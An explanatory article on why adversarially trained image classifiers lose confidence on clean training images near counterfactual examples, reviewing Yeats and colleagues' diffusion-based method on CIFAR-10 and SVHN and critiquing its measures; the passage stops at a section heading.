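# Why robust classifiers lose confidence on clean training data that lie near counterfactual examples

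## Adversarial training, confidence and counterfactual examples

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set of labelled images, and after ordinary training a large network labels nearly all of those images correctly and with high confidence. But someone with access to the network can change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most successful remedy so far, produces a robust classifier by training the network on pictures altered in this way. As a side effect, the robust classifier mislabels some of its own unaltered training images or is unsure of them.

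Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, reported that robust classifiers lose confidence more on clean training images that a small change could turn into a genuine member of another class. They measured this pattern with one network design on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They proposed that adversarial training forces the classifier to ignore the features that separate the two classes, but this is a hypothesis, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

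### Confidence and distance

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier gives each class a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and predicts the class with the highest. Confidence is the probability given to a particular class, so it is ambiguous unless the class is specified. Confidence in the predicted class and confidence in the true class are the same only when the prediction is right. For example, if a network assigns a picture of a cat 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", its confidence is 0.6 in the predicted class and 0.3 in the true class.

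Robust classifiers are generally less confident than standard ones. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust classifiers with standard classifiers of the same design and found that the robust ones had lower confidence in the predicted class, even on clean images (those with no added perturbation). This general difference accounts for some of the loss of confidence, but it doesn't explain why certain training images lose so much more than others.

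"Small change" also needs a measure. To a computer, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), here on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length, added to the image. Two norms are in common use for its size:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm adds up the change over the whole image, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. An L2 limit of 1 allows one number to change from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 to change by about 0.018 each. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, allows every number to change by about 0.031. Changing every number by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, so limits in the two norms are not interchangeable. The training radius, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation, in a stated norm,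 that adversarial training defends against. Yeats and colleagues used the L2 norm, with radii up to 2 on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.4 on SVHN.

### How adversarial training works

Standard training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. It is zero when the network gives the true class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst perturbation of each image in place of the image itself:

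$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches all perturbations within the radius for the one with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula reduces to standard training. The label $y$ stays the same for every $\delta$, which assumes that no perturbation within the radius changes what the picture shows.

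The allowed perturbations include no change ($\delta = 0$), so the worst loss within the radius is at least as high as the loss on the clean image. A robust classifier that misclassifies a clean training image therefore does not meet the adversarial training objective at that image.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which goes as follows for each training image:

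1. Start from a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Take a step of fixed size. Under L-infinity, every number moves up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient. Under L2, the image moves along the gradient itself.
4. If the step has left the permitted region, go back to the nearest point inside it. Under L-infinity this means clipping each number, and under L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$.
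5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights to lower the loss at the final point.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. PGD can miss the true maximum of the loss, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. Attacks of this kind that do much better are therefore probably rare.

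### What robustness costs

In the same experiments a standard network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a robust one 87.3%. Under a twenty-step PGD attack the robust network's accuracy was 45.8%. The cost rises with the radius, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Yeats and colleagues show:

| Training radius (L2) | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy under PGD of radius 0.5 |
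|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 93.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.9% | 54.7% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 54.5% |
| 1.5 | 66.2% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 47.5% |

These networks are small, and the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard classifiers has since narrowed, though it has not closed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 published robust classifiers with standard ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifiers' clean accuracy was lower than that of standard networks of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and 3.5 points at an L2 radius of 0.5. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the L-infinity comparison reached 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

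All these figures are for test images, which the network never saw in training, so the lower scores could just mean that robust classifiers generalise less well. But Yeats and colleagues report that, in their experience, the drop begins on the training images, which poor generalisation cannot explain.

### Robust and non-robust features

By 2024 the trade-off had a standard explanation. Its mathematical part comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which constructs an artificial task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95. Many other features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but the average of enough of them predicts the class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift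 every feature by $2\eta$ can move all those means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average of the weak features then predicts the wrong class, while $x_1$ barely changes because its values are much larger than the shift.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate) has accuracy under this attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

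After the attack, an example whose $x_1$ is right looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose $x_1$ is wrong. Such clean examples make up a fraction $1-p$ of the data, and an accurate classifier has to get most of them right by relying on the weak features. Under attack, relying on those features gives the wrong answer. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data does not help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the distribution itself.

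Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, carried the idea over to photographs. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the class, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

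A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second: it predicts the class, but a perturbation within the radius can reverse it.

To show that standard networks use such features, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy was still 43.7% when all images from a given class received the same new label, so that their visible content consistently indicated the wrong class. The tiny perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

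On this account, a standard classifier relies partly on patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people, and adversarial training lowers accuracy by stopping it from using them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites these two papers as the explanations of the trade-off. But the relabelling experiment shows only that *some* non-robust features are incomprehensible to humans, so the general claim goes further than the evidence. Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on the perturbation radius, and a larger radius makes more features non-robust. Even a semantic feature, one that people use to tell an image's class, is non-robust if a perturbation within the radius can reverse it. Yeats and colleagues hold that the overlap between semantic and non-robust features is large.

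Two further papers qualify the account in other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot of one particular network rather than any feature of the data. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) challenges the converse idea, that whatever survives adversarial training is what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The test was deliberately harsh, and each of the four classifiers matched the human choice only about half the time, which is chance, on images built to split it from another model. On the same set of images, 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make them agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed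 with one another 81.3% of the time.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced part of the loss in clean accuracy to particular training images rather than features. They identified CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Training with weaker perturbations on those images raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. These images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, but not necessarily close to a real member of another class.

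### Counterfactual and adversarial examples

Searching for an input that is close to the original but gets a different answer can produce both adversarial and counterfactual examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main difference lies in the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified to be useful in an attack, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. To show this, he imagined a perfect classifier. A search for the image nearest to a 3 that this classifier calls a 9 will return a real 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two must be different.

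Usage varies. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual by a change in the *classifier's* answer. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, cite his distinction but take the unfinished intermediate steps of a counterfactual search as their adversarial examples. For Yeats and colleagues the *true* class has to change, and that is the sense that matters here. A counterfactual example (CE) is an image changed as little as possible so that its true class, as a person would judge it, becomes a different one. The definition makes no reference to any classifier's answer, which leaves four possible outcomes when someone changes an image:

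| | Classifier's answer stays | Classifier's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True class stays** | Correct robustness | Adversarial example |
| **True class changes** | Excessive invariance | Change correctly recognised |

Distance alone does not determine which row an altered image belongs in. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) shows a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse next to a copy in which no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255. People who look at the copy no longer see a horse. The copy came from a routine attack on a robust classifier, and the classifier's new answer counts as an error on the benchmark.

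The same attack, with the same limit, fooled that classifier on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then judged the altered images. By the team's criterion, 1,902 still showed their original class, which makes them adversarial examples in the strict sense. Most of the other 727 had become unclear, but in 39% of them the majority of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the classifier. These proportions are rough because there were few judges and the human ones all belonged to the research team.

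## Finding the counterfactual examples close to an image

A test of whether robust classifiers lose confidence near counterfactual examples must find those examples without using the classifier being tested. The usual search modifies an image along the classifier's gradient until the predicted class changes. If the classifier gives a picture 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", a small change is usually enough to make "dog" the top class, whereas a picture with 0.99 for "cat" usually needs a larger one. Images on which the classifier is unsure would then have close "counterfactuals" regardless of what they showed, so the search method itself would produce a correlation between closeness and low confidence.

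Following the gradient of a standard classifier also tends to lead to adversarial examples instead of counterfactuals, as Goldwasser and Hooker describe in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Adding an image generator does not always help. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that a generator steered by a non-robust classifier produced adversarial examples that did not belong to the target class. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), the gradients of a standard classifier were often too weak to change the image much, and the remedy was to add the gradients of a robust one. Because Yeats and colleagues wanted to test robust classifiers, they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned from images and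 labels without any classifier.

### Diffusion models, the score and guidance

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Its training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $n$, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t n, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

The time $t$ runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (almost pure noise), so $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 while $\sigma_t$ rises. A neural network learns to predict $n$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

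The predicted noise also indicates where probable images lie. Let $p_t$ be the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. The score is the gradient of $\log p_t$ with respect to the pixels, which is the direction of change that makes the noisy image more probable fastest. The network's prediction $\hat n$ approximates the score, apart from a minus sign and a factor $\sigma_t$:

$$\hat n(x_t, t) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_x \log p_t(x_t)$$

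The minus sign is there because noise carries an image away from the probable ones.

To obtain an image of a chosen class, the network also needs the label. An older technique, classifier guidance, adds the gradient of a separate classifier at every step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observed that this resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier. Their alternative trains a single diffusion network with the labels and, some of the time, without them. Yeats and colleagues withheld the label 30% of the time. The sampler then combines the two predictions, here for a target class $y'$:

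$$\hat n^{\,w} = (1+w)\,\hat n(x_t, y', t) - w\,\hat n(x_t, t)$$

The weight $w$ amplifies the difference the label makes to the predicted noise. If the network predicts noise of 0.30 for one pixel value with the label "dog" and 0.28 without it, then with $w = 15$ the guided prediction is $16 \times 0.30 - 15 \times 0.28 = 0.60$. The formula contains no classifier gradient, so a step along it is not a gradient attack on a classifier. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that a large weight makes images fit their labels better but also makes them less diverse.

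### Keeping the new image close to the original

Guidance alone would produce a dog with no relation to the cat in the original photograph. Yeats and colleagues keep the generated image similar to the original by multiplying two probability distributions. One is the diffusion model's distribution of images of the target class. The other is a "neighbourhood" centred on the original image, with a standard deviation $\sigma_{CE}$ for each pixel value. An image has a high probability under the product only if it is a plausible dog and resembles the original.

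The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score of the product is the sum of the two scores. The diffusion network supplies one score, and the neighbourhood formula gives the other. At each step the sampler adds them and continues as usual. The original image enters only through the neighbourhood formula, not as an input to the network.

This procedure is approximate because, at each noise level, the sampler multiplies two separately blurred distributions, which differs from blurring their product. Even with a perfect network, the samples would only roughly follow the intended distribution.

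**The Gaussian neighbourhood.** If the neighbourhood is a normal distribution centred on the original image $\mu$, adding noise gives another normal distribution, with mean $\alpha_t\mu$ and variance $\alpha_t^2\sigma_{CE}^2 + \sigma_t^2$. Its score is

$$g_t = \frac{\alpha_t\mu - x_t}{\alpha_t^2\sigma_{CE}^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

Take one pixel value that is 0.5 in the original and 0.9 in the current noisy image, at a moment when $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$. With $\sigma_{CE} = 0.2$:

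$$g_t = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.9}{0.8^2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.6^2} = \frac{-0.5}{0.3856} \approx -1.30$$

The negative sign means the pull is downwards, towards the original. If the sampler multiplies the score by a step size of 0.004, the pull lowers the value from 0.900 to about 0.895. The diffusion model's own score and fresh noise also change the value.

The pull grows stronger as the noise fades. Early on, when $\sigma_t$ is close to 1, it is about as large as the gap between $x_t$ and $\alpha_t\mu$. At the end, when $\sigma_t$ is close to 0, it is $1/0.2^2 = 25$ times that gap. The sampler can therefore settle the broad layout of the new image before the original image constrains it tightly.

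The equations that Yeats and colleagues print contain a discrepancy. They modify the predicted noise, which by their own convention is $-\sigma_t$ times the score, so the neighbourhood term should also carry the factor $\sigma_t$:

$$\hat n^{\,G} = \hat n^{\,w} - \sigma_t\, g_t$$

The printed equations for both neighbourhoods subtract the score without the factor $\sigma_t$. In the example above, the correct change to the predicted noise is $+0.78$, but the printed equations give $+1.30$. When $\sigma_t$ falls to 0.1, the printed term is ten times too large. Yeats and colleagues do not state which form their code used. If the code worked with scores throughout, only the notation is wrong, but if it followed the printed equations, it held the examples closer to their originals than $\sigma_{CE}$ implies.

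**The Boltzmann-inspired neighbourhood.** The other version has a sharp peak at the original value. For a single pixel value its density is

$$b(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{CE}}\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,|x-\mu|}{\sigma_{CE}}\right)$$

This is the Laplace distribution. Without noise, its score has the same size, $\sqrt{2}/\sigma_{CE}$, however far the value has moved, and always points back to $\mu$. With noise, the exact score is numerically unstable, so Yeats and colleagues replace it with a straight line cut off at both ends:

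$$b_t' = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\alpha_t\sigma_{CE}}\,\mathrm{hardtanh}\big(\gamma_t\,(x_t - \alpha_t\mu)\big)$$

$$\gamma_t = \frac{\sqrt2}{\alpha_t\sigma_{CE}} - \frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma_t\sqrt\pi}\cdot\frac{e^{-u^2}}{\mathrm{erfc}(u)}, \qquad u = \frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t\sigma_{CE}}$$

The function hardtanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 as they are and cuts off anything beyond. The term erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tail of a normal distribution. The slope $\gamma_t$ is always negative, so the pull is towards the original. For the pixel value in the example it comes to −1.30, the same as the Gaussian pull to two decimals. The two neighbourhoods only come apart when little noise is left. With $\sigma_{CE} = 0.2$ and no noise at all, the pulls are:

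| Change to one pixel value | Gaussian pull | Boltzmann-inspired pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.1 |

The Gaussian barely penalizes tiny changes, so they can remain all over the image. The Boltzmann-inspired version pushes a tiny change toward zero as strongly as a large one, so the change disappears unless it makes the image fit the target class much better. The remaining changes are concentrated in fewer places.

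This explains the sparsity, but the formula alone does not guarantee a smaller total change, because it penalizes large changes less than the Gaussian does. Yeats and colleagues measured the changes and found that the Boltzmann-inspired examples had a lower L2 distance from their originals than the Gaussian ones, and fewer pixel values that had changed by more than 0.02. They used the Boltzmann-inspired version in all their later experiments.

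### Settings and quality checks

The main experiments use a guidance weight of 15, a neighbourhood scale of 0.2 and 1,000 denoising steps. The scale does not cap the total distance, because independent changes of 0.2 in all 3,072 values of an image would give an L2 norm of about 11. Yeats and colleagues took 10,000 training images from each dataset and generated two examples per image for each of the ten classes, including the image's own class, or 200,000 examples per dataset. Yeats's doctoral dissertation, *Advancing Regularization Methods for Interpretable and Robust Deep Learning* (2024), extended the work to STL10, another set of photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

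To check quality, Yeats and colleagues gave the examples to standard classifiers, which mostly predicted the target class. They took this as a sign that the changes were meaningful. The generator never used these classifiers, so the agreement cannot come from an attack on them. But standard classifiers also respond to patterns that people cannot see, as the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed, and a diffusion model trained on the same photographs may reproduce such patterns. Human judges would be needed to determine whether people also see the target class.

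The check went less well on SVHN, where standard classifiers agreed with the target class much less often on the diffusion examples than on examples generated by a robust classifier with a training radius of 0.4. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier may have made some adversarial changes, which would raise its score without altering the digit. They also suggest that diffusion models tend to ignore the label when images are as simple as house numbers, in which case the sampler removes noise without changing the digit. They found cases of both when they inspected the images.

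Failures of the second kind affect the measurement because an image that keeps its old digit has probably changed little, so it is wrongly counted as a close counterfactual example. Two examples per class, for ten classes and each of 10,000 images, make exactly 200,000, so Yeats and colleagues seem to have discarded none.

They also used the distances to classify images. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they generated examples of all ten classes and predicted the class whose examples were closest on average. This was right about 85% of the time, far above chance, so the distances carry information about class. The errors, about 15% of cases, show that the method does not always find the smallest possible changes, since an image needs no change to belong to its own class.

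### Other ways to generate the examples

Yeats and colleagues compared their Boltzmann-inspired diffusion method with using robust classifiers to generate the examples, since robust classifiers' gradients change images more visibly than standard classifiers' do. They moved each image along the gradient for the target class in steps of 0.05 until the classifier's confidence in that class reached 0.9 or they had taken 200 steps. The diffusion method's examples were at least as close to the original images as the robust classifiers' were. But the 0.9 threshold probably favours the diffusion method, because robust classifiers are seldom very confident, so reaching it may require a large change to the image.

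Most recent methods use the classifier to find counterfactual examples because they aim to explain its decisions. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to an image and then removes it under the guidance of the classifier being explained. It allows changes mainly in the 5% or 10% of the image where that classifier's gradient is largest. This works well for finding what would change the classifier's answer, but using it to measure how close the true classes are would bring back the circularity that Yeats and colleagues set out to avoid.

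Results on CIFAR-10 in *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a generator trained without a classifier can leave many images in their old class. *CounterFlow* trains a network to move images directly from one class to another by flow matching, a technique related to diffusion. When the training also rewarded the desired answer from a standard classifier, that classifier assigned every result to the target class. Without the reward, it assigned only 68.9% of them to that class. The perfect score is weak evidence that the true class changed, since the training aimed directly at that score. With a robust classifier in place of the standard one, 83.5% of the results reached the target class, and as a group they resembled real images of that class more closely.

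### What the distance measures

If an example really belongs to another class, its distance from the original is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest class change. Two random draws per class may have missed a closer example. Strong guidance probably raises the bound, because it tends to produce clear members of the target class rather than borderline ones. In an illustration with three overlapping classes, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance moves the samples of each class away from the other two. At a guidance weight of 15, an example may lie well beyond the point where a person would first change their answer.

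Yeats and colleagues then relate confidence to the *average* distance from an image to its counterfactual examples. But their hypothesis is that close examples cause a conflict, and a single nearby class would be enough to cause it. An image of a cat that is very close to the dog class but far from the other eight could have an unremarkable average. The smallest distance would test the hypothesis more directly, although it would be more sensitive to failed examples.

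Some of the distance may come from the generator itself. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives L2 distances for attacked CIFAR-10 images that a diffusion model cleaned by adding and then removing noise. The images were about 1.0 to 1.2 from their originals before cleaning and about 3.6 after, although nothing pushed them towards another class. That procedure does not keep the image within a neighbourhood, so the figure does not apply directly here. The examples that Yeats and colleagues generated for each image's own class could serve as a baseline, since any distance there does not come from a change of class.

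Contrast also affects CE distance. Halving the contrast of two images halves the L2 distance between them, so faint digits on a grey wall are closer to each other than bold digits are. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a faint digit is easier to turn into another digit. But CE distance could be a proxy for contrast, a much simpler property that doesn't require a diffusion model to compute.

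An image's typicality could have a similar effect. A photograph with odd colours or an unusual background may need a large change before the diffusion model treats it as a probable member of any class, including its own. A long distance would then indicate that the image is unusual rather than that its class is clear.

Yeats and colleagues also used images generated by robust classifiers as starting points, and found that the counterfactual examples of these images were farther away, on average, than those of the original photographs. They conclude that the gradients of robust classifiers point towards regions far from counterfactual examples. The distances would also grow if the generated images had more contrast or were less typical of the dataset. Yeats and colleagues report no comparison of images with equal contrast and equal probability under the diffusion model, which would help to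 separate these explanations.

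## What robust classifiers do with images that have close counterfactual examples

Yeats and colleagues used 200,000 counterfactual examples per dataset to compare each training image's average CE distance with robust classifiers' outputs on the clean image. They also ran the classifiers on the counterfactual examples to test whether their predictions change when the true class does. The clean-image comparison established that the classifiers are less confident on images near counterfactual examples, and the predictions on the counterfactual examples are the main evidence for the proposed cause.

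### The classifiers

All the classifiers are WideResNet-40 networks, a standard design with 40 layers. For each training radius, Yeats and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 or SVHN with eight-step PGD under the L2 norm. The loss of clean test accuracy, some 35 points at a radius of 2 on CIFAR-10, is much lower on SVHN, where the radii are smaller:

| Training radius (L2) | Accuracy on clean SVHN test images | Accuracy under PGD of radius 0.2 | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
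|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 96.75% | 77.46% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 95.63% | 86.42% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 95.41% | 86.84% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 93.09% | 85.43% | 92% |

The last column divides attacked accuracy by clean accuracy to estimate the share of correct answers that survive the attack, assuming that an attack hardly ever corrects a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, under an attack of radius 0.5, the same share is 6% for the standard classifier, 64% at a training radius of 0.5 and 81% at a training radius of 2. Correct answers therefore keep getting more stable as the training radius grows, even after accuracy under attack has started to fall. The classifier trained at radius 2 is still wrong on about four in ten clean test images.

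### Confidence and average distance

On clean training images, confidence rises with average CE distance. Yeats and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to confidence against this distance accounts for 39% of the variance in confidence on CIFAR-10 ($r^2 = 0.39$) and 24% on SVHN ($r^2 = 0.24$).

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| $r^2$ | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Correlation $r$ | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Variance in confidence left unexplained | 61% | 76% |
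| Reduction in the typical error when predicting confidence from distance | 22% | 13% |
| Chance that, of two random images, the one with the longer distance has the higher confidence | about 71% | about 66% |

The reduction in error is calculated from the fact that the typical error shrinks to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its original size. The last row uses the formula $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is exact only if both quantities are normally distributed. Confidence is not normally distributed because it cannot exceed 1, so the percentages in that row are only a guide.

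A correlation of 0.62 is substantial, given that average distance is a single number computed without any classifier. It is also very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, since with 10,000 images the standard error of $r$ is about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, or less than 0.01 on both datasets. But a linear relationship with average distance leaves most of the variation in confidence unexplained. The classifier must be confident on many images with close counterfactual examples and unsure on many with distant ones.

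The clean training images that robust classifiers misclassify also tend to have closer counterfactual examples than the ones they classify correctly.

### Which radius, which probability, which distance

The paper's text does not give the training radius behind the two $r^2$ figures, which matters because the radius affects how much confidence varies. A standard classifier, trained at a radius of 0, is close to fully confident on nearly all its training images, so distance has almost no variation to explain. At a radius of 2, confidence varies a lot. A higher $r^2$ at one radius than at another could therefore simply reflect a wider spread of confidence.

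Breaking the results down by radius would also test the hypothesis more sharply than a single correlation can. If close counterfactual examples cause the loss of confidence, it should appear first in the images with the closest counterfactual examples, then in images with more distant ones as the radius grows. If the loss is general, confidence should fall from the start for images at all distances.

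Yeats and colleagues also don't specify in the text whether "confidence" is the probability of the true class or of the predicted one. The two differ only on misclassified images, where the true class can never have a probability above 0.5 because some other class has at least as much. If they plotted the true class, the correlation with confidence and the tendency of misclassified images to have closer counterfactual examples are partly the same finding. If they plotted the predicted class, the correlation is separate evidence that the classifier is unsure near counterfactual examples, and not just wrong.

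It is also unclear from the text whether the average distance includes the two of each image's twenty examples that belong to the image's own class. They would make up only a tenth of the average, but their distance doesn't measure how close another class is.

Averaging is a more serious problem, because the hypothesis concerns the nearest class and an average can put two images in the wrong order. For example, one image might have a counterfactual example of one class at a distance of 2 and examples of the other eight at 6, while a second image has examples of all nine other classes at 5. The averages are about 5.6 and 5, so the second image counts as closer to its counterfactual examples, even though only the first has one within a training radius of 2.

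It is hard to say whether this weakens or strengthens the correlation. If the average is a noisy measure of the distance to the nearest other class, the correlation with that nearest distance would be higher than 0.62. But the average may predict confidence for a different reason. An image close to *every* other class is likely to be faint, blurred or otherwise indistinct, and a classifier could be unsure of it even if no particular neighbour interferes with training. Correlating confidence with the nearest distance on the same examples would help distinguish these explanations.

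Several things could explain the weaker correlation on SVHN. The SVHN classifiers have smaller radii and make fewer errors, which probably leaves less variation in confidence. The SVHN counterfactual examples are also of lower quality, since some kept their original digit. Random errors in the distances would weaken the correlation, because the observed $r$ would equal the true one multiplied by the square root of the distances' reliability (the share of their variance that is not error). With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.63 would come out as 0.49, so the underlying relationship could be as strong as on CIFAR-10. But the errors are probably not random. The generator may fail more often on some digits than on others, and if those digits are also easy or hard to classify, the failures could raise or lower the correlation.

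### Answers on the counterfactual examples

When a counterfactual example starts from an image of a cat and aims at a dog, Yeats and colleagues count "dog" (the target class) as correct. By that standard, robust classifiers do very poorly on examples whose target class differs from the source class. They often answer "cat" (the source class) instead, and they do so more often as the training radius grows. Standard classifiers mostly give the target class for such images.

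Predicting the source label is stronger evidence than low accuracy that a classifier ignores the change from cat to dog. Such a classifier would keep predicting "cat", while a generally weak one would make many kinds of errors. However, counterfactual examples are designed to resemble their originals, so a weak classifier's errors would also lean towards the source class.

The examples generated for each image's own class serve as a control. They come from the same diffusion model, with the same guidance and the same pull towards the original, but are meant to keep the original's class. Robust classifiers are about as accurate on these examples as on clean images. This rules out the explanation that they fail on generated images in general, for instance because the diffusion model leaves blur or traces of noise, since that would lower accuracy on both the own-class and the counterfactual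 examples.

The two sets in the control also differ in other ways. An image needs no change to remain in its own class, so the own-class examples probably differ less from their originals. They are also likely to be clearer pictures, because the guidance and the pull towards the original both favour the same class. When the target is a different class, the two oppose each other, and the result may be a compromise that people would also find hard to classify. A fairer control would compare own-class and different-class examples that are equally far from their originals, and include only those whose class people agree on.

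People's judgement also matters because the diffusion model might have put patterns into the examples that people cannot see. A standard classifier could then label an image a dog while it still looks like a cat. The robust classifier would be right to answer "cat", and what looks like excessive invariance would be correct robustness. This is most likely on SVHN, where some digits did not visibly change.

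The share of retained labels also has a statistical problem, because it is calculated over a different set of images at each radius. Yeats and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got right in their original form, which makes sense because a classifier cannot keep a correct answer it never gave. But robust classifiers with larger radii get fewer images right, so the set shrinks as the radius grows.

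Imagine 100 images, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Every classifier keeps the source label on 60% of the examples made from easy images and on 20% of those made from hard ones. A classifier that gets all 100 originals right has a retained share of 40%. Another gets the 50 easy images right but only 10 of the hard ones. Its retained share is

$$\frac{50\times 0.6 + 10\times 0.2}{60} \approx 53\%$$

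The share rises by 13 points even though neither classifier is more invariant than the other on any image. The real bias may be smaller, because the remaining images tend to have more distant counterfactual examples, and larger changes should be easier to detect. Counting only the images that every classifier gets right, at every radius, would remove the bias.

A robust classifier can have low confidence on an image and also keep the source label on its counterfactual example because it cannot tell the two apart. For a cat and its dog counterfactual, it would then have to give both pictures nearly the same probabilities, perhaps 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". It would label the cat correctly with low confidence and mislabel the dog as a cat. This explanation could be checked without a new experiment by seeing whether the low-confidence images are the ones whose counterfactual examples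 keep the source label.

Yeats and colleagues describe the link between distance and confidence as an association, but in the introduction to the dissertation, Yeats writes that the closeness of counterfactual examples *causes* robust networks to become invariant to some semantic features. The same passage places the examples "near the bounds commonly used in adversarial training", so some may lie outside them. Adversarial training directly penalizes a change of answer only within the bounds. If a classifier still gives the source label to an example outside them, it must have extended its invariance further than training around that one image required.

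### The collapse of training on SVHN

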